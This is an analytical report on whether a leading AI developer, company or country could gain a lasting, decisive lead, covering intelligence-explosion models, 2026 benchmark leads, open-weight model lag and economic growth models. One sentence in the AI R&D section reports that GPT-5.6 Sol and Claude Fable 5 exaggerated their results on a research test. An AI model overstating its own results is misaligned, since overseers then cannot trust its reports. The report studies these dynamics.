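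Tasks that AI cannot do also limit how much it can speed up research. If AI did 90 percent of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast. At 99 percent, the limit would be a hundred times. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others in which an explosion is still possible if automation advances quickly enough, but that model includes improvements to hardware as well as software. There are no good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

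A shortage of data could slow progress in some fields more than others. In mathematics and programming, a model can make its own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. In biology, it may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. So a leader could pull away in software while its lead in medicine stayed about the same.

Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible but uncertain. They think the productivity gains from automating AI research had not reached the necessary threshold by September 2026, though newer systems were probably approaching it. Ord, who is more doubtful, told the podcast host Wiblin (2026) that self-improvement probably would not set off an explosion, though he still found one credible.

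### Feedback loops that take time

Most models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish a better system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the *generation time*. It might be seconds for a change to the software around a model, months for a new training run, and decades for a new way of making chips.

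In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described an explosion driven by faster computers. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years and AI does all the work needed for the next doubling. The AI now runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. In this model, infinitely many doublings take a total of four years.

This works only because the generation time shrinks towards zero. Ord proves that if the generation time has any minimum, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each loop adds. If no loop in Solomonoff's example could take less than three months, speeds would double every three months after three and a half years, a 16-fold increase each year. That is extremely fast, but the growth rate would no longer rise.

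In practice, each cycle of self-improvement seems likely to have a minimum length. Large training runs can currently take three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training, but Ord expects each kind of loop to eventually reach a minimum time.

His result also weakens Yudkowsky's argument that self-improvement must either stall or explode. Steady exponential growth is an unlikely coincidence if the loop can keep speeding up without limit. But if the loop reaches its shortest possible time and each pass adds about the same percentage, growth should be steady and exponential, though much faster than before.

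### What happens to the lead afterwards

Ord describes an explosion in phases, and the same time lead gives the leader a different advantage in each phase. The table uses the earlier example of a follower that stays one year behind while doubling times fall from a year to three months.

| Phase | Time for capability to double | Level lead |
|---|---|---|
| People do the research | 12 months | 2 times |
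| AI takes over and the loop gets shorter | falling | rising from 2 towards 16 times |
| The loop is as short as it can be | 3 months | 16 times |
| Capability nears a ceiling | rising again | falling towards nothing |

Ord mentions in passing that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that one competitor wins everything. The table shows the same widening during the acceleration, but the gap stops growing once the loop reaches its minimum duration, and it closes if both competitors approach the same limit.

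A ceiling can also end a much larger lead quickly. Suppose neither the leader nor the follower in the hyperbolic example can go above 1,000. The leader reaches 1,000 just before year 10, when it is about 112 times ahead of the follower. A year later the follower is at about 83, so the lead is down to about 12 times, and six weeks after that the two are level. A follower that kept going would catch up without copying anything, unless the leader had used that time to stop it.

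Nobody knows how far self-improvement could go, and the limit may differ between competitors. Ord points out that progress could stop long before it reached the physical limits on computing. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible AI. Some skills might also require training data that nobody has. An early leader that had pushed an inferior design to its limit could lose to a follower that started later with a better one.

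## Leads among AI developers so far

The best public evidence on leads in AI comes from tests that outsiders run on every new model. The firm Artificial Analysis combines about ten of these tests into an Intelligence Index. First place on the index changed hands at least five times between January and November 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

In January OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 50 points, against 49 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* called a three-way tie. Google took the lead in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By the end of April OpenAI led again with GPT-5.5, three points ahead of both rivals, as Artificial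 Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) shows. In June the leader was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on October 28, when only selected users had access to it. Three weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google's next release, Gemini 4 Neon, slightly above Carbon but third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

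First place has changed hands, and several developers have been near the top at the same time. The margins are small enough that the choice of tests could decide the order. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65 percent.

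OpenAI and Anthropic have also reached some of the biggest results in theoretical computer science at about the same time. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-made refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month and said its model had found the core algorithm on October 16. On November 23, both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been an open problem since the late 1970s.

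These pairs suggest that the two companies have systems of similar ability, but the results may not be independent. A company that sees a rival publish has a reason to release whatever results it already has, and once others learn that a problem has been solved, they know it is worth attempting. The order of publication is also poor evidence of which company reached a result first.

### How far behind the followers are

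Researchers have mostly measured the gap between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

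The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on November 4, and the lag then grew by a day every day. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, avoid this problem by averaging the lag over every day of a period, using Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Two other studies cover only cybersecurity: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI.

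| What the researchers compared | Period | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks (Edwards and Emberson) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Many benchmarks (Edwards and Emberson) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Many benchmarks (Raschka) | December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
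| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The time lead has stayed at about three or four months since 2023, though it is longer in cybersecurity. Raschka's figures for the lag at release also show no clear trend, with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026.

If progress speeds up, a developer's lead in capability can grow even while its lead in time stays the same. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought that the lag had shrunk in months, but that "the months are denser now."

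Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, while the length open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months. At the closed models' rate, open models' lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can handle tasks 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as long. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

Forecasts of when open-source models will reach the frontier have a poor record. *Prediction*, a post by Dborin on an AI company's blog, gave December 3, 2026 in its title as the date of a frontier open-source model. On that day, Raschka found the best open model three months behind the frontier. Dborin's own estimate of the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months, and it was a better guide than the date in the title.

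Epoch AI's four-month figure is also a low estimate of open models' lag. Over the same months, open models trailed by an average of 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart. Part of the difference is because Edwards and Emberson count an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the average lag would be six months.

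### Why the real gap may be larger

Developers often train toward well-known public tests, which raises scores more than ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones and about 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private questions. On this measure the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Edwards and Emberson's index uses public benchmarks, so it may miss much of the difference.

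Closed developers also hold back some of their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About five months after the announcement, a Chinese company released an open model with comparable skills.

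Suppose a closed developer keeps a model to itself for three months before releasing it, while an open developer publishes as soon as training ends. If the open developer matches the closed model four months after its release, the real lag is seven months. A developer that keeps its best models for internal research could be even further ahead, and outside tests would not show it.

Followers can hold models back too, so the bias does not always favour the leader. The gap between open and closed models is also not the same as the gap between China and the United States. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most popular open ones, kept its largest Qwen3 model closed, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025).

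### What happened to OpenAI's lead in the market

OpenAI did not build the first chatbot, but ChatGPT was the early leader when the market took off after November 2022. The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from about 87 percent at the start of 2025 to about 65 percent a year later, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from about 5 percent to more than 20 percent. OpenAI was still growing, because the market grew faster than its share shrank. Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, counted about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults.

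OpenAI lost its lead in business spending on language models. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

One likely reason for the difference is that businesses can switch more easily than consumers. A company usually reaches a model through a standard programming interface and may need to change only a few lines of code to use another. A person who has used ChatGPT for two years is in the habit of using it and has a history of conversations there.

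The lead has changed faster among open models. Meta's Llama was the most prominent family until DeepSeek released R1, and Qwen then took the lead. According to Technically, Llama's share of the new models that developers build from existing ones fell from about 40 percent in late 2023 to about 10 percent in March 2026.

Which developers look dominant also depends on the measure. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) reports that Chinese developers' models accounted for about three-quarters of the tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between hundreds of models. American models had 81 percent of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. Many OpenRouter customers look for the cheapest model that can do a job, so its traffic is a poor guide to what ordinary users choose.

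Popular models don't necessarily earn much money. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open, but that closed developers took 96 percent of model revenue there in mid-2025. The figures are a year apart, but customers seem willing to pay a good deal for models a few months closer to the frontier.

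### Whether AI models tend towards monopoly

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) gave reasons why the market could become more concentrated. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but serving each additional customer is cheap. If a model costs $1 billion to train and $10 a year per customer to run, its first-year cost is $110 per customer with 10 million customers and $20 with 100 million. Developers can also spread the training cost over many markets, because the same model can do many kinds of work. Korinek and Vipra described competition among the leading developers as fierce, but worried that one of them could come to dominate the market, or that firms controlling chips, cloud services or popular software could use that position to favour their own models.

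In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) put less weight on the models themselves than on whether a developer can keep its knowledge to itself and whether a newcomer needs assets that established firms control. In AI, knowledge is hard to protect, but data centres and access to customers are concentrated in a few large firms. They therefore expect a small group of established companies to dominate, with newcomers in subordinate roles.

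So far, the market looks more like a small group of competitors than a monopoly. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantive providers of closed models. Gemini's rise fits the second argument particularly well, because Google could put it in front of existing users of its search engine and phones. Anthropic's rise fits it less well, since in 2023 it was a small company without its own data centres or a popular consumer product, though it relied on money and computing power from Amazon and Google.

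The advantage of scale also wears off quickly. If rivals can match a new model within four months, its developer has only that long to charge high prices and recover the training cost before paying to train another. Large developers can afford to train new models more often than small ones, but each generation gives rivals another chance to catch up.

### How rivals copy

Much of the knowledge reaches rivals through publication. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, it also published a technical report and parts of the software it uses to run large models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Competitors can study the weights and build on them. The leading closed developers publish much less, so knowledge spreads best this way among open developers.

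Researchers also take know-how with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines, which released its first open model in July 2026. Courts in California, where most of these companies are based, generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

A follower can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which researchers call *distillation*. Zvi thinks Moonshot clearly did this with Claude, but that it explains only part of Kimi K3's performance. The policy analyst Dean Ball also doubts that distillation alone could explain such a strong model, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. Kimi K3 did much worse in cybersecurity and mathematics than on popular benchmarks, which The Decoder considers a possible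 sign of distillation.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps a follower progress faster. But the follower cannot start until the leader releases the stronger model, and it mainly gains abilities that model already has. A developer can prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, though it then gives up the revenue from selling access.

### Chips and money

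Copying has let followers train models with far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. It estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released six and a half months earlier, took about 86 times as many, though it labels that estimate speculative. The two models scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index.

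Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, was surprised that the closed developers' advantage in computing power had not widened their lead. But chips still limit followers, and American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy. Days after announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it could not meet demand. Zvi attributes many of the model's gains to its size, 2.8 trillion parameters, and expects Moonshot to need a while before it can make another such jump.

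A free model can still be expensive to run. Mozilla's settings for running Kimi K3 list at least 64 specialised chips. On Mozilla's chart of hardware needs, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

Over a longer period, money may matter more than skill. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert treats the future of open models as a question of economics more than ability, because investment depends on revenue. He also thinks closed developers could pull away in one technical area, continuous training on user feedback. That would produce increasing returns, since a model with more users would improve faster and attract still more users.

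### Whether AI research by AI is widening the leads

AI agents already do a good deal of routine research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of this increase may reflect changes in which tasks people chose to hand over. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

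OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. But people still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a Russian report on the study, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

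Inventing a new method is much harder for AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to find a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both exaggerated their results. The test used only one technique, and another might have given quite different numbers.

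Agents did no better when the goal was a whole research paper. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a study in which agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but kept pursuing ideas that were not working. Each spent less than half its budget.

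AI does far better when a program can score every attempt. Researchers at Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two people spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. If most AI research can be turned into problems that a program can score, the poor results on open-ended work may not hold developers back for long.

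The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026, mainly because it estimates that AI is already speeding up research at one company. This is compatible with Owen and Bye's result, because agents that cannot invent methods can still save a lot of time for the people who do. How much time they save is hard to say. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, points out that reports of AI's contribution are biased towards successes, and that faster progress becomes visible only after a developer has built the resulting model. Naam argues in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

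If AI made one developer's research one and a half times as fast and did nothing for its rivals, that developer would gain about six months on them in a year. Public models show no such gain so far. First place keeps moving between three companies, and the average lag of open models was only about a month longer in early 2026 than in 2023–2025. A company could still have a larger lead in models it has not released.

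Rivals also benefit from the speed-up, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell their agents to anyone who can pay. The advantage then goes to the developers that can afford to use agents most. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. Few smaller developers could afford that much, and none can buy models that other developers keep for internal use.

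## Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In recent history, national economies have grown at fairly steady rates, doubling about every 30 years, so a country that starts eight times as big as another tends to stay about eight times as big. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers what might happen if growth kept speeding up instead.

If AI and robots could do all human work, a country could invest its output in extra workers as easily as in extra machines. Those workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger, so the biggest economy would grow fastest, as in the hyperbolic example. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

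Suppose one economy is 50 percent bigger than another and both grow by 3 percent a year. The smaller one is then 14 years behind. If growth later speeds up and the smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, it stays 14 years behind. Once both economies are doubling every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as big and produces more than 99 percent of their combined output.

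The leading country would not have to attack anyone or break international rules. Davidson therefore treats faster growth as a peaceful route to a decisive strategic advantage, and leaves aside whether other countries would go to war to prevent it.

### Why the leader needs more than half

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries that trade use one another's products to grow, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries traded only with each other, their combined economy would be three times as big as the US economy and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

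A bare majority of world output is not very useful, though. The table shows how large the bigger of two blocs must become, as a multiple of its starting size, to reach a given share of world output. It uses the hyperbolic formula and assumes that the blocs neither trade with nor copy each other.

| Bigger bloc's starting share | Growth needed to reach 90% | Growth needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
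| 51% | 196 times | 2,401 times |
| 60% | 16 times | 196 times |
| 70% | 6 times | 74 times |

The world economy has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820. A bloc that starts with 51 percent of world output would have to grow far more than that to reach 99 percent, and it might run into a limit to growth first.

Davidson thinks the US could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output because of its lead in AI. He cites Britain, whose share rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. If the US made the same eightfold gain relative to the rest of the world, its share would reach about 73 percent. China's would reach about 67 percent with the same gain. But Britain's share had reached about 5 percent by 1820 and never doubled after that. If the US gained only as much as Britain did after 1820, its share would stay below 40 percent.

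*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, lists estimates of the economic effects of AI that can do only part of human work. The highest is a 45 percent rise in US output over ten years. If the US gained all of that and other countries gained nothing, the US share of world output would rise from 25 to 33 percent.

The same list includes a 2001 estimate by Hanson that output could grow by 45 percent a year if machines could do all human work. If US output grew that fast while everyone else's grew by 3 percent, the US would produce more than half of world output after a little over three years. A six-month head start, which is closer to the leads AI developers have had so far, would raise its share to only 28 percent. Davidson thinks output might eventually double in a matter of weeks. If it doubled every month, a head start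 of less than two months would be enough for the US to pass half of world output.

The country that leads in AI may not end up with the most output. In *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the US and China, the US keeps a steady lead as long as AI mainly assists workers. Once AI agents produce things independently, growth depends on how many agents a country has and how capable they are. China can then narrow the gap and, under some conditions, overtake the US.

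An alliance might not need to grow at all to produce more than half of world output. By Davidson's figures, the US, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce about 50.5 percent at market exchange rates. Adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, their share is little more than a third. The adjusted figure is probably the better guide for a bloc that has to supply itself, because it is closer to the quantity of goods each country makes.

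### The cost of cutting off trade

No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Davidson accepts that a country trying to replace such suppliers overnight would suffer badly. In his example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, so a leader that had more than half of world output still has more than half. If its output were doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate a trade deal that kept it ahead.

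His example assumes that a break hurts both sides equally. If the leader instead starts with 60 percent of output and falls to a third of its previous level, while the other countries keep trading with each other and lose only half, the two sides end up the same size and the leader loses its majority. Important suppliers also have bargaining power, because a company such as ASML could wait a few months and sell to whoever was second.

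### Keeping technology at home

Davidson finds the third objection, that followers can copy the leader, the hardest to answer. Followers may need only a hint. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer, it published a graph of performance against computing power. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Buyers can also take apart any chip, phone or robot that a country exports to see how it works.

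To stop the copying, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales by its own companies. Both companies gain from such a sale, but the buyer's country also learns something about how to make the product, which neither company has a reason to care about. A country that blocked these sales would be poorer in the short run but would gain a larger share of a smaller world economy. Davidson doubts that most Americans would want to exclude other democracies on those terms.

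Most of the world's factories and manual workers are also outside any one country. Suppose several American companies sell the best AI in the world. They would compete to show German workers how to build robots with German machines, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany. German companies might keep most of the profit, whereas a single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of it itself. Banning such sales would cost the American companies much revenue and might hand their customers to Chinese rivals.

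The US currently shares technology with most countries rather than hoarding it. The Council of Economic Advisers presents technology exports as a way to achieve global dominance, and the US has formed Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains that includes Japan and Qatar. But export controls on AI chips restrict some countries, and Davidson sees these controls as an early version of a bloc that shares technology internally and withholds it from authoritarian states.

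### Whether the winners would turn on each other

The last objection is that a winning bloc could itself split. Suppose 100 people each control one percent of the world economy. Any 51 of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. After seven rounds only two people would be left. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first round.

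Davidson thinks the objection fails in at least two cases. A shared ideology, such as democracy, could unite a bloc against outsiders without giving any part of it a reason to break away. Or the winner could be a single country, whose government could stop half of its economy from splitting off.

His reply works better for a country than for an alliance. The US produces almost exactly half of the six-member group's output. If the group outgrew everyone else and the US grew slightly faster than its partners, it could outgrow them next. The allies would have to rely on American goodwill, or on an agreement they could enforce before then.

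Davidson concludes that the leading country in AI probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen through an American-led bloc aimed at authoritarian countries. Alternatively, a small group could seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI systems to run the government and block trade. He is unsure whether copying by other countries would keep the leader below 90 percent of world output.

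### Whether secrets would still leak

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks a leader could keep its technology to itself more easily. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), he supposed that AI would make innovation 10 to 100 times as fast but speed up leaks and spying only a little, because they depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo expects one AI project to leak far less than a whole economy.

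In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later wrote that this argument confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a field produces 100 ideas a year, a project with 100 secret ideas is a year ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put it about five weeks ahead. A project that produces only a small fraction of all progress will therefore find it hard to keep a lead of several years while everyone speeds up.

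He still disagreed with Davidson in 2025. He argued that once AI does the research, the number of people who know the important secrets will fall towards zero, and a rival cannot place a human spy among AI systems in a data centre. He thinks the developer could easily stop the AIs from leaking. Engineers abroad could still take products apart, but only at human speed. If progress were 100 times as fast as now, a three-month delay in copying a product would be like falling 25 years behind at today's pace.

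Davidson answered that followers would also use AI to speed up their copying. If copying also became 100 times as fast, the three months would shrink to about a day. He also suspects that selling and publishing spread far more technology than spying does. So the dispute is mostly about whether followers would have AI nearly as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo is imagining a leader whose rivals would have nothing comparable for months or even years.

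In a simplified version of the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's knowledge at a rate proportional to the gap between them. Suppose the leader's research adds 2 more units a year than the follower's, and the follower absorbs knowledge at a rate of half the gap per year. The gap settles at 4 units, where the follower absorbs 2 units a year, matching the leader's research advantage. If research becomes ten times as fast but absorption does not, the gap settles at 40 units. If both become ten times as fast, it stays at 4.

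Experience so far fits Davidson's view better, since developers sell access to models close to their best and open models follow within months. But this is little evidence of what would happen if a developer stopped selling access, which is the case that worries Kokotajlo. Theft is also a weakness in his scenario, because when AI systems hold all the knowledge, a thief who copies the best model's files gets most of the research staff at once.

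### Resources in space

A country could also pull ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might multiply its output enormously. Forethought treats this as a separate argument because it could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90 percent of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once that technology approaches its limits, other countries catch up and the leader's share falls. But if the leader has claimed the solar system in the meantime, it keeps the larger share even when everyone has the same technology.

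Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 90 percent of these resources. The answer depends partly on how fast the claims grow. If two countries expand into space at the same rate and each keeps whatever it reaches first, the ratio of their final shares equals the level lead, 2^(T/D), when the resources run out. With a time lead (T) and a doubling time (D) of one year each, the leader gets two-thirds. If claims double every three months instead, it gets 94 percent. These figures assume that the follower accepts the result, but a country that expected to lose almost everything would have a strong reason to interfere early.

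Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, and finds it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would have to use it to build factories and robots before rivals caught up. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion in capital and a nine-month lead would have to double its capital every month to exceed that. At one doubling a year, Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work, it would take more than eight years. He has since said that the better starting point is the end of a software intelligence explosion, when faster doubling is more likely. A company would, though, find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals.

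### RAND's model of a widening lead

Davidson's main argument depends on output growth that keeps accelerating. Sytsma asks whether ordinary economic feedback could also make a lead permanent. He defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a regime in which this feedback keeps widening an initial lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Because this depends on the direction in which the gap is moving, a leader can have a decisive economic advantage while only slightly ahead, or lack one while far ahead.

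The model has two blocs and assumes that AI can do all human work. It follows three gaps between them, all measured as logarithms: the quality of their technology (Δx), how widely they use AI (Δz) and how much hardware they have (Δh). After the initial head start is over, the gaps change as follows:

dΔx/dt = λxΔx + βΔz

dΔz/dt = λzΔz + ρΔx − (a penalty if Δz exceeds Δh)

dΔh/dt = λhΔh + μΔy

The first term in each equation is the gap equation with its own λ. The other terms link the gaps. β measures how much a bloc improves its technology by using it widely, and ρ measures how strongly better technology increases use. Δy is the gap in income, and μ measures how much of that gap the leader turns into extra hardware. If hardware is scarce, a bloc cannot use as much AI as it would like, and Δh replaces Δz in the first equation.

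With plentiful hardware and a negative λx, the gaps widen if

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop in which use improves technology and better technology increases use. The right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps. Suppose β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λs are −0.2. If the technology and deployment gaps are equal, each loses 20 percent of its size a year to catching up and gains 90 percent from the other. Both gaps then grow by 70 percent a year and double about every year. If β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λs are −0.25, the loop is too weak to offset catching up, and the gaps halve about every four years.

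When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, the gaps widen if βμ > λx(λh + μ), so the leader has to turn its extra income into hardware fast enough to keep pulling ahead. The table applies this condition and the previous one to three of Sytsma's examples.

| Strength of the links | Each λ | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (β 0.9, ρ 0.9, μ 0.1) | −0.20 | 0.81 > 0.04, widens | 0.09 > 0.02, widens |
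| Medium (β 0.2, ρ 0.4, μ 0.05) | −0.15 | 0.08 > 0.0225, widens | 0.01 < 0.015, closes |
| Weak (β 0.05, ρ 0.1, μ 0.01) | −0.25 | 0.005 < 0.0625, closes | 0.0005 < 0.06, closes |

In the medium case, a hardware shortage protects the follower. In the strong case, it only slows the leader, and the gaps between them double about every four and a half years instead of every year. A leader can therefore pull away even if its technology leaks steadily, as long as it keeps building data centres faster than the follower. Sytsma concludes that export controls aimed only at the most advanced AI may not be enough, since China could gain an advantage by using AI widely and building infrastructure quickly.

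### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. The table shows the state of each run after 20 years, averaged over the fast and slow cases.

| Length of head start | Gap closing | Gap widening, but under 100-fold | Income gap of 100-fold or more |
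|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

About a fifth of runs converged whatever the length of the head start, and about half reached a 100-fold gap in income. A longer head start made the gap grow large sooner but hardly affected whether it grew. In runs where the gap widened without reaching 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years averaged only about 30 percent more than the follower's.

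In 96 percent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, λx was positive, meaning that better technology directly sped up its own improvement. The median time to reach that gap was about 10 years in these runs and 14.5 years in the others, almost all of which depended on turning income into hardware.

Sytsma then tested whether a follower could prevent a 100-fold gap by acting when the leader's income was five times its own. In the strongest version of *full-stack denial*, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies and slows its research. This prevented the gap in 11.5 percent of the runs with self-reinforcing technology and in 92.8 percent of the others. A milder policy of keeping the leader's products out of other markets prevented it, at best, in less than 1 percent of the runs with self-reinforcing technology and 19 percent of the others. Acting earlier generally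 worked better than acting more forcefully later.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

The headline results depend heavily on the range chosen for λx. Sytsma drew it uniformly from −0.30 to +0.50, and in his model any positive value makes the gap widen. So 62.5 percent of the runs diverge by assumption, whatever the other parameters are.

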